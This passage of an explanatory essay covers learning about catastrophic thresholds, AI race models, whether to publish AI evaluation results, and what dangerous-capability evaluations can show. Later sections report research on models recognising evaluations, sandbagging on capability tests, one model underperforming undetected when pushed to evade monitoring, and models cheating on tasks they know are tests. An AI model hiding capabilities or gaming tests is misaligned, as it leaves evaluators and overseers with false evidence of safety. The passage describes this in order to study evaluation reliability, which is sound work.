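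Approaching a threshold of this kind is a poor way to learn about it. If crossing is visible at once and nothing else is uncertain, the planner can write the whole plan in advance, because the only new information that could change it is the crossing itself, which comes too late. A trial can still be worthwhile if the damage can be repaired. Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, study a pollutant whose damage a manager can reverse at some cost, so crossing the threshold doesn't end the experiment.

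The aquifer can illustrate the difference. Suppose the town knows that a depth of 80 is safe and thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 80 to 120. Each extra unit of depth is worth 1 a year for ten years, and the town can make one test before settling on a depth for those years. If it tests y units deeper and lets the sea in, it pays 100 for repairs and returns to 80. Ignoring the water gained during the test, the expected gain is

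(1 − y/40) × 10y − (y/40) × 100.

This is highest at y = 15, where the test is worth 56. If crossing instead destroyed the aquifer, the town would also lose the 800 units of water it could safely have pumped over ten years. No test is worthwhile once the loss exceeds 400, so the town would stay at 80.

If the town can repair the aquifer, even a failed test provides useful information. A crossing at 95 shows that the threshold lies between 80 and 95. With ten more years of use ahead, a second test at 82.5 would have a small positive value, although it might let seawater in again. Groeneveld and colleagues likewise find that the best sequence of experiments can cross the same threshold several times. In their model, a higher discount rate reduces experimentation because its benefits come later. Experimentation doesn't consistently rise or fall as repair costs increase. One likely reason is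 that when repairs are very cheap, a manager would take the risk even without expecting to learn from it, and when they are very expensive, no experiment is worth it.

When harm arrives long after its cause, a step that has caused no harm so far is weaker evidence of safety. Liski and Salanié compare the problem to skating on thin ice, where the first crack comes before the ice breaks. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of triggering a catastrophe that would take 20 years on average to arrive. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that the step triggered one is still 6.3%, and it takes about 50 years to fall below 1%. If the planner takes a new step every year, most of the evidence about the early steps will arrive after the later ones have been taken. The best policy may therefore be to pause experimenting and resume later, as in Liski and Salanié's lockdown example.

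### When one failure is irrecoverable

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they design programs that learn by trial and error. Most of their methods try every option at least once, on the assumption that later gains can make up for early mistakes. Liaw and Plaut (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In their model, a program faces a series of situations and either acts or abstains in each one. It earns and learns nothing when it abstains. When it acts, it can earn at most 1, but its losses have no limit.

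They prove that if the program may meet sufficiently extreme situations, always acting on the first turn can lead to an infinite expected loss relative to the best choices. They also prove that caution can't always solve the problem. If every situation is very different from anything familiar, the program can't tell a world in which acting is always good from one in which it is disastrous. Trying even once may lose as much as the program could hope to gain, but never trying gives up those gains if the world is good, so no method can guarantee results close to the best possible.

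Liaw and Plaut's own method acts only in situations fairly close to a familiar one known to be safe, and only where its evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. It relies on their assumption that similar situations have similar outcomes, so a small step away from a safe case can do only limited damage. A threshold breaks that assumption, because pumping safely at 79 doesn't limit the damage at 81.

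Small trials and gradual release are safest when the possible loss shrinks with the size of the trial. If one failure could be irrecoverable at any scale, a smaller trial doesn't help much, and confidence has to come from evidence gathered without exposure. Gans's argument applies best to the harms he mainly has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which people may be able to reduce after they appear. It gives much weaker support to releasing a system that might cause permanent catastrophe to find out whether it does.

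### Which AI harms a laboratory can reveal

Gans expects laboratory tests to work when a process behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world. Regulators already rely on such tests for medicines, building materials and many other physical products. For AI, this suggests that developers can study some dangerous capabilities before release, such as whether a model can break into a computer network built for the test. The result depends mostly on the model and its tools, though a later section considers how reliable such tests are.

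Harms that depend on how people respond are harder to study in advance, because a laboratory can measure a direct effect but not what happens once millions of people have adjusted to it. Gans gives the example of education, where AI may make students harder to assess and less motivated at first, but may later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short test could therefore lead a regulator to block something useful. A test can also understate harm, since a new social media algorithm may look harmless at first and have wider effects on behaviour after release.

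Many harms can be only partly measured without exposure. A developer can test whether a model gives useful instructions for a cyberattack, but how many people would follow them and how well defenders would respond may become clear only in use. A laboratory test can rule out some harms by showing that the model lacks the capability, but it doesn't measure the rest.

The value of a laboratory test depends on whether adoption can be reversed. With a 30% chance of harm and the payoffs in the table, a perfect free test is worth 7 to a planner who would otherwise adopt nothing. If adoption is reversible, learning from use is worth 5, so the test adds only 2. If adoption is irreversible, learning from use is worth nothing, so the test adds the full 7.

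## Information shared among rivals and partners

A perfect free test can't harm a planner who decides alone, because the planner can always ignore the result. This argument fails when several parties see the result, because a party that ignores it can't stop the others from acting on it. If the others relax their precautions or start to race, that party may end up worse off than if nobody had run the test.

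The level of precaution that would be best for all the parties together can differ from the level each party chooses for itself, given what it expects the others to do. Information can raise one level and lower the other.

### Known and unknown thresholds for a shared disaster

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) used a laboratory game to show this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Ten players each start with €11 to spend and decide how many chips to buy for a common pool. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool pays €0.05 to each player, whoever bought it. If the pool ends up below a threshold, every player loses €15. The chips stand for cuts in emissions and the loss for a climate catastrophe, though the instructions did not mention climate.

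Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150, and nine players buy 15 chips each. If the tenth also buys 15, that player ends up with €12.50. If the tenth buys only the ten cheap chips, the pool falls short and the player ends up with €2.25. Each contribution is needed to reach the threshold, so nobody gains by contributing less. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes nature as enforcing such an agreement. The players still need to trust one another, because no player can reach the threshold alone.

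Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, one more chip lowers each player's expected loss by €0.15 and pays each of them €0.05. It is worth €2 to the group, twice the price of an expensive chip, so the group does best with a total of 200. But the buyer receives only €0.20 of that €2. If the other nine players buy 20 chips each, the tenth gains €8 by buying only the ten cheap ones, and costs the others €18 between them. Leaving other people to pay for something that benefits everyone is called free riding.

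For a range of width R, an extra chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 to its buyer, which covers the €1 price only if R is at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore predicted that groups would cooperate when the range was narrower than this and fail when it was wider.

The experiment used five ranges for the threshold, each with an expected value of 150. Ten groups of ten students played each version. Before buying, players proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

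| Range of the threshold | Best total for the group | Average total bought | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 155 | 154 | 80% | 4 certain to; 6 had a 30–80% chance |
| 140–160 | 160 | 117 | 55% | None |
| 135–165 | 165 | 113 | 46% | None |
| 100–200 | 200 | 77 | 18% | 1 had a 7% chance |

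When the range narrows from 100–200 to exactly 150, the best total for the group falls by a quarter, but the total players buy almost doubles. A single planner controlling all ten players would use the better information to buy fewer chips, but the groups bought more because the information made free riding costly to the free rider.

Information about the size of the loss had no such effect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had run the versions with the narrowest and widest threshold ranges, and two more in which the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. When players knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and the other two failed because one player in each bought far fewer chips than pledged. When players knew only the threshold, all ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew neither, groups bought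 an average of only 80 chips, and even the best group had an 80% chance of the loss.

The range of uncertainty at which cooperation fails depends on how much each player stands to lose. If that loss were €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would move from 15.8 to 158, and even at the widest range in the experiment, each player would have a reason to contribute if the others did. Narrowing a threshold estimate therefore matters most for collective action when the remaining uncertainty is close to the dividing line.

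Groups in these experiments knew the range from the start and chose only once. A real-world warning would probably arrive after years of uncertainty and failed cooperation. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested that situation with 240 people in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each player could put up to $40 into a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

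| Information | Average total contributed | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known to be $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the vaguer one had no clear effect. With only ten groups in each version, the rise from 30% to 70% could have been due to chance. A fifth of the groups with the precise warning reached the $132 needed to be safe.

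In this game, better information also raised the total contribution that was best for the group. With a range of $0–240, full safety would have cost the players everything they had, so the best total was about $107. After the precise warning, it was $132. The groups that never received a warning gave $101, close to what was best for them together, so free riding explains little of the difference between them and the groups that received the precise warning.

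### Good news about other people's efforts

People can also respond to news about how well others are protecting them. In *Information and Collective Risk Reduction*, Shogren (1990) studies households that contribute voluntarily to a shared programme without knowing how much their neighbours' contributions protect them. "Good news" raises their estimate of that protection, and "sharper" news makes the estimate less uncertain.

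If the programme reduces the size of a loss, sharper good news lowers contributions, provided that households do not become more averse to a given risk as they get richer and that the marginal benefit of protection is linear or convex in the amount of protection.

Suppose two households each buy flood protection at a cost of 4 per unit. A household with Z units of protection suffers damage of (10 − Z)²/2, so another unit is worth about 10 − Z to it. At first, each thinks its neighbour's units are equally likely to protect it fully or not at all, so it counts half of them and buys 4 units itself. If they learn that the protection is fully shared, each buys only 3. The best amount for the two together would be 4 each, because every unit protects both homes. The jointly best amount was 4.4 each before the news, so the news lowers it by 0.4 but lowers what each household buys by 1.

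Shogren concludes that the same kind of news can raise contributions if the programme reduces the probability of the loss. This doesn't hold in a simple case where households care only about expected cost and already know how much their neighbours' contributions protect them. Each household wants a fixed amount of total protection, so it still buys less when it learns that more of that protection comes from its neighbours.

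### Races that trade safety for speed

The players in the threshold games share an interest in avoiding the loss. Rivals in a race also want to beat one another, and information about who is ahead can lower precaution. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone.

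A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With two teams, their combined expected payoff is (2 − e) times the winner's safety. Full safety is therefore always best for the two together, and information affects only how much safety they choose.

When two teams have e = 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, and μ = 2, both choose full safety if neither knows its own capability or the other's. A small cut in safety would raise a team's chance of winning, but it would also risk disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, and the gain never exceeds the loss.

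If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/2. A weak team takes more risk because it expects to lose otherwise. The stronger team still wins, so a disaster is likely only when both teams are weak.

If both capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it chose a safety level above 0.3, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety almost to zero. The leader therefore drops to 0.3 and wins with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Applying the model's formulas to two teams gives these probabilities of disaster:

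| Enmity e | Highest capability μ | Neither capability known | Each knows its own | Both public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the second row, capabilities range widely. Two teams are rarely both weak, but they are more often close in capability, so publishing their capabilities raises the danger several times. In the last row, publication makes the race safer than if each team knows only its own capability. Halving enmity doubles the safety a leader can maintain with a given small lead, because a laggard that is less averse to losing will take less risk to overtake. When capabilities are private, halving enmity raises each team's safety by only a third.

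The first row also shows where the rule about free information fails. When neither team's capability is known, each team expects a payoff of 0.50. If one team secretly learned both capabilities while its rival kept choosing full safety, its expected payoff would rise to 0.71, so the information helps a team whose rival does not react. If both teams learn the capabilities, each expects only 0.29.

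### How much a small lead matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, a state whose score is ahead by k wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−mk)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. As m grows, the result approaches the earlier model, in which any lead is enough.

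For two states that know they are equally capable, the model's equations give a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), capped at 1. With enmity of 1, they choose 0.10 at m = 20, 0.33 at m = 6 and full safety at m = 2 or below. If a small lead barely changes the odds, learning that the race is close gives a state little reason to cut corners. Learning that the race is not close can still lead both states to compete less.

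Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore conclude that public capabilities are safer than private ones unless the race is highly decisive. Even then, making capabilities public increases the danger only if enmity is also high. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, public capabilities become more dangerous than private ones at about m = 6. The difference can be slight. At the same values of enmity and capability, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that the race is at least as safe when states don't know even their own capability.

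They also find that risk rises if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, as it would if both states tested dangerous systems. A state that cuts its safety then bears only part of the resulting danger. The safety that states choose can fall by half when neither state's capability is known, enmity is 1, and both states' safety matters equally.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases illustrate their argument but don't test it. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built up its missiles quickly, but by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. They use this case to show the danger of private information, but the Americans held a false estimate, while the states in the model know how capabilities are distributed. To show the danger of public information in a close race,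 they cite the 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite, which led President Eisenhower to speed up the American programme.

A race can be dangerous even when it isn't close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A state that is behind waits to deploy a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, provided the two are only moderately hostile or its own capability is low. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this line of work finds that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Publishing evidence of a large lead could therefore reduce the risk between mild rivals but increase it between bitter ones.

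### Watching a rival over time

In both race models, each team chooses its safety level once. When rivals meet repeatedly, each can hold back as long as the other does, but this works only if they can detect a breach soon enough. Suppose that, after accounting for the shared risk, two developers each gain 3 a month if both hold back and 1 a month if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 a month and the other gains nothing. The contest has a 10% chance of ending each month.

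If both developers hold back throughout, each expects a total of 30. If one secretly races and the other notices after six months and starts racing too, the one that cheated expects 28.7, so it does better to hold back. If the other takes seven months to notice, the one that cheated expects 30.9, and the agreement fails.

In the AI race modeled in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research creates a disaster hazard that all firms share, and rivals observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes related work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common hazard. Racing can continue forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back. Secrecy can therefore protect rivals in a single contest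 but undermine a lasting agreement to go slowly. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### Publishing the results of AI evaluations

If a dangerous-capability evaluation shows that a model can break into well-defended computer networks, rival developers learn that a serious hazard is closer than they thought, which may make them more careful. They also learn that the model's developer may be ahead of them, which may make them hurry.

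Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, warn of this second effect. Dangerous capabilities often accompany general ability, so a developer that sees a rival's results may discover that it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. Results published before a product's release could also alert competitors to it and lead them to rush their own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise argues that breakthrough announcements push rivals to release quickly and cut planned safety evaluations short, but it does not measure how often this happens.

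Developers could publish full results, report only that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or disclose results only to an evaluator or regulator. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers could share threshold reports with each other, setting the thresholds high to avoid revealing detail and releasing more information at deployment.

In the race model, such a report can still be dangerous. In this example, the two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2, and each team knows its own capability. The figures below come from solving the model for each kind of disclosure.

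| What the rivals learn about each other | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| Exact capability | 42% |
| Whether capability is above 1 | 50% |
| Whether capability is above 1.8 | 41% |

A threshold in the middle of the range does more harm than full publication. Without any report, a team with a capability of 1.2 expects to beat most possible rivals and chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it learns that its rival is also above 1, it knows that it is probably behind and drops to 0.1. Full publication would at least have shown some teams that they were far enough ahead to be careful. A higher threshold does less harm because usually neither team has crossed it, and teams that learn this behave as they would have without the report.

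Disclosing information only to a regulator doesn't change the rivals' beliefs, so the probability of disaster stays at 33% if the regulator does nothing. If the regulator can require full safety from both teams, the probability falls to zero. The benefit of confidential disclosure therefore depends on the regulator's power to act. An independent evaluator with no authority over the developer can't stop a race, even though it can check the developer's claims.

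These figures describe a bitter race in which the smallest lead decides the outcome and rivals learn nothing about the hazard from the reports. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result favours openness where luck matters more. Publication also has benefits that the race model leaves out. Shevlane and colleagues note that reports of concerning results can help other developers avoid training risky systems, and that outsiders can criticise a risk assessment only if they see it. However, full publication carries a further risk, because proof that an AI model can help with a new kind of attack may encourage others to invest in one.

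Developers can warn one another about some dangers without revealing much about who is ahead. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers could promptly tell one another about unexpected alignment problems, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. By default, developers would describe the model's training only in outline, but they would give more detail if a particular class of training methods was causing the problem.

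## What AI capability evaluations can reveal about danger

Rivals and regulators can react sensibly to an evaluation only if they know how much its results show. AI evaluations can show convincingly that a model has a dangerous capability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder. Evaluations therefore tend to give stronger grounds for adding a safeguard than for removing one.

### From a set of tasks to a judgement about harm

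A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe Google DeepMind's approach. Its researchers first identify plausible ways someone could cause severe harm with a model's help. They then choose tasks that stand in for the capabilities this person would need, and decide what score would mean that misuse is possible. If the model scores lower, the developer can argue that it needs no safeguards against that misuse. Shah and colleagues call this an "inability" safety case, a safety case being a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

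A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance. They can improve the instructions, train the model further, or give it tools and more time. They also need to stop refusals from hiding a capability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests "helpful-only" versions that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. In one test, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was far from able to run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The ordinary version refused the task, and that refusal alone would have revealed little about its ability.

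Estimating harm takes more than a score. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for these evaluations, separates what a model knows, how often it refuses, and how harmful its answers are. A model may know dangerous facts but refuse to share them, or refuse nearly every request but give usable answers to the rest. Harm also depends on who has access to the model, what they could have done without it, and how well other people defend themselves. The next section describes a biology trial that measured part of this directly.

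### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

Most evaluations set a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model breaks into a practice computer network, it can break into at least that network, and the main doubt is whether it had seen the solution before. If it fails, it may lack the capability, or the testers may not have found a way to get the model to use it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one part of elicitation, the token budget, affects test scores. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave up to 12 models much larger budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score by about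 12 percentage points. On two sets of software tasks and one of medical questions, larger budgets added little more than 1 point at most.

McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models usually made better use of large budgets, so a test with a budget that was adequate for last year's model may understate what this year's can do. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple, so their results are also a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

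A model's score can also change with its scaffold, the software that connects it to its tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. It adds that METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

When a model fails to show a dangerous capability, testers could be more confident in that result if they had tried at least as hard as a real attacker would. Shah and colleagues warn that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's policy for listing better prompts, further training and tools as ways to avoid underestimating a model without linking them to what attackers could plausibly do.

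More effort doesn't solve the problem if the model may be deliberately underperforming. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the capability. A safety case that relies only on behaviour must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concluded that, in practice, tests at the time could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

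### A model of how often tests miss danger

Testers can also miss a capability because they have no good test for the level of danger an AI system has reached. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, study this problem with a theoretical model. They put danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and assume that testers can order their tests by the level of danger each one detects. A system always fails tests for levels above its true level. Tests detect each level u that the system has reached at a rate r(u), called the test sensitivity. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

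Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a system has passed a danger threshold T, and the system's true level is y. The chance that the tests miss the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from T to y.

If the sensitivity has the same value k at every level, this is e^(−k(y − T)). The table shows the formula's values for a system at level 10. Basic sensitivities of 0.5 and 2 reproduce the results that Bova and colleagues report.

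| Sensitivity of the tests | Threshold | Chance of missing the crossing, basic sensitivity 0.5 | Basic sensitivity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same at every level | 5 | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| Falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 5 | 41% | 9% |
| Falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 8 | 82% | 82% |

Even fairly weak tests will usually detect that a system has crossed the threshold if they cover every level, but they may detect it late. If sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, a system one level past the threshold still has a 61% chance of escaping detection. If sensitivity drops above level 6, perhaps because nobody has funded harder tests, a threshold of 8 is nearly useless, however good the easier tests are.

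If all the effort goes into harder tests, the regulator would eventually learn that a system had passed the threshold, but would get little warning beforehand. For example, if the sensitivity is only 0.1 up to level 6, a system at level 5 gets an average estimate of about 1. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a testing budget between the levels near the current estimate and higher ones. They also argue that competition between developers can leave too little time and money for the harder tests.

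In the simplest case, with constant sensitivity, the estimate is on average about 1/k below the true level. A regulator who knew k could correct for this, but Bova and colleagues examined published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and concluded that their sensitivities were hard to infer. Real evaluations also produce false alarms, and danger has more than one dimension, since a combination of capabilities can be more dangerous than any of them alone. Bova and colleagues consider deliberate underperformance only as a reason why sensitivity might fall at higher levels.

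### When a negative result can justify dropping a safeguard

Bova and colleagues' model leaves out the costs of safeguards and harm, so it can't show what a developer should do when a test finds nothing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it without a safeguard causes a loss of 100. A safeguard that costs 5 prevents the whole loss, so it is worth using whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. Without a test, the developer therefore uses the safeguard.

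Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of safe models and correctly flags 70% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. The test clears 90 of the dangerous ones and 665 of the safe ones, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

90/(90 + 665) = 12%.

This is well below 30% but still above 5%, so the developer should keep the safeguard whatever the test result, which means the test has no value for this decision.

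If the test instead flags 95% of dangerous models, it clears only 15 of them. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is then 15/680, or 2.2%, and the developer can drop the safeguard for cleared models. It still uses the safeguard after a positive result, which occurs 32% of the time, at an average cost of 1.6. Dangerous models that the test misses add an expected loss of 1.5. The total is 3.1 instead of 5, so the test is worth 1.9.

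With this false-alarm rate, the test has value only if it detects more than about 88% of dangerous models. A false alarm matters much less than a missed danger, because it costs the developer only 5 rather than a net 95. A test that detected 95% of dangerous models but wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones would still be worth 1.4.

The weaker test, which detects 70% of dangerous models, would be useful to a developer that starts without a safeguard. If the safeguard cost 40, the developer wouldn't buy it at a 30% chance of danger. But a positive result would raise that chance to 86%, making the safeguard worth buying, so the test would be worth 11.2. An evaluation that often misses danger can therefore be good enough to justify adding an expensive safeguard but not removing a cheap one.

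*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a general rule for how strong a negative result has to be, based on the prior odds of danger and the relative severity of the two possible mistakes. In this example, a negative result must be at least 8.1 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. That ratio is 95/30, or about 3.2, for the test that detects 70% of dangerous models, and 95/5, or 19, for the test that detects 95%.

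To calculate this ratio, testers need to know how often their methods work on a model that has the capability. Kaur recommends measuring this on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. Testers also need to know how often the same methods flag a safe model, which is harder to measure.

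Repeating the weaker test could also help. If two runs were both negative and their errors were independent, the chance of danger would fall to 4.1%, just low enough to drop the safeguard. But if both runs failed to draw out the capability for the same reason, such as a poor scaffold, the second would add no information. Kaur counts an expert's long series of attempts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each attempt builds on the last.

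Evaluations need far more prompts to assess rare failures than common ones. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that two rates of harmful answers are equally likely, one half the other, and who judges an unsafe release to be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the higher rate is 1%, 915 independent prompts without a harmful answer are enough to justify release. If the higher rate is 0.01%, the regulator needs about 92,000. Most of the widely used test sets that Kaur examined have only a few hundred prompts, and the largest has 2,100.

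### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that a dangerous model performs in the test as it would in use, which may not be true if it can tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could, when asked, tell records of evaluations from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every evaluation as more test-like than every real conversation. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families tested.

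Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests without being asked, provided the models answered honestly. They did not measure whether models act on what they recognise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on this as mixed, citing one study in which explicit reasoning about being tested had little effect on open-weight models' answers and another in which it made a model refuse more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effects differed in size and direction between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link in open-weight models between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, but it examined behaviour in depth in only one model.

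These studies mostly concern how safely a model behaves, not whether it hides a skill. Deliberate underperformance on a capability test is called sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes earlier research in which leading models did worse on dangerous tasks while keeping their general performance. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted.

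Even a small amount of sandbagging could change the developer's decision in the earlier example. Suppose the test flags 95% of dangerous models that perform at their full ability, but some dangerous models recognise the test and hide the capability. The last column assumes that the developer doesn't know this and still drops the safeguard after every negative result.

| Share of dangerous models that hide the capability | Dangerous models detected | Chance of danger after a negative result | Value of the test |
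|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2.2% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 90% | 4.2% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 86% | 6.1% | −0.8 |
| 30% | 67% | 13.1% | −6.2 |

If more than about 7% of dangerous models hide the capability, the developer should keep the safeguard even after a negative result. If it relies on that result, it does worse than it would have without the test. Good's theorem still holds, because it assumes that people correctly judge how likely each result is. A developer that knew about the hiding would ignore the result, so the test would have no value to it.

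A positive control may not reveal the problem. Kaur notes that if the tested model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, the detection rate from the reference model overstates how well the test works. Developers can also look for signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic used a model to check 1,000 sampled records from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for underperformance and refusals. In the same post, thezvi warns against counting on models to keep revealing an intention to sandbag in their reasoning.

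A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it realizes that a simulation has no real consequences, or may cheat because it knows the task is a test. Overestimating the danger in this way would lead to unnecessary safeguards, which in the example cost far less than missed dangers.

### Tests that every strong model passes

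Developers often begin by testing models on tasks that are easier than causing real harm, because failing an easy task is good evidence that a model can't do the harder one. Such a test saturates when models score so highly that it no longer separates them. Developers then lose their evidence that the models can't cause the harm, but the high scores don't show that they can.

Anthropic (2026) reported this problem in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model and its safety tests. In a passage quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated most of the company's automated evaluations, so they no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out the level of autonomy at which its policy calls for stronger protection.

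In the error-rate example, a saturated test flags nearly every capable model, whether or not it is dangerous. A test that flags 99% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones is worth less than 0.1, although it misses almost no danger. After 93% of results, the developer keeps the safeguard, as it would have without the test. A developer that doesn't use a safeguard by default also learns little, because a positive result raises the chance of danger only from 30% to 32%.

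Harder tests can restore some of the information lost when a model reaches the top score on an evaluation. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for an earlier model. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a second test, which left room to measure further progress. Because the model might have seen older flaws during training, OpenAI also built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months, but testers have to keep replacing the flaws as later models train on newer data.

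### How long a result lasts

An evaluation covers one version of a model, with particular tools and a particular amount of effort. The UK AI Security Institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A result for one version may therefore not hold for another, even one with the same name.

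A model's dangers can also change while the model stays the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of a system tested under restricted access that later gets stronger tools, different users or a new institutional setting. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that models that fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation, so someone may later draw out a capability the original testers missed.

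In the error-rate example, a negative result from the better test leaves a 2.2% chance of danger. Suppose new tools or techniques have a 1% chance each month of making a safe model dangerous. After three months, the chance of danger is 5.1%, and the developer should restore the safeguard or test again. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the files needed to run it, can't take them back, so it should consider the later risk before release.

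An alarming result usually stays accurate for longer than a reassuring one, because new tools and better techniques seldom remove a capability. But the harm the capability would cause can change. If defenders repair the flaws that a model can exploit, the developer may have good reason to relax a safeguard even though the model is as capable as before.

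## How AI developers have changed safeguards after evaluation results

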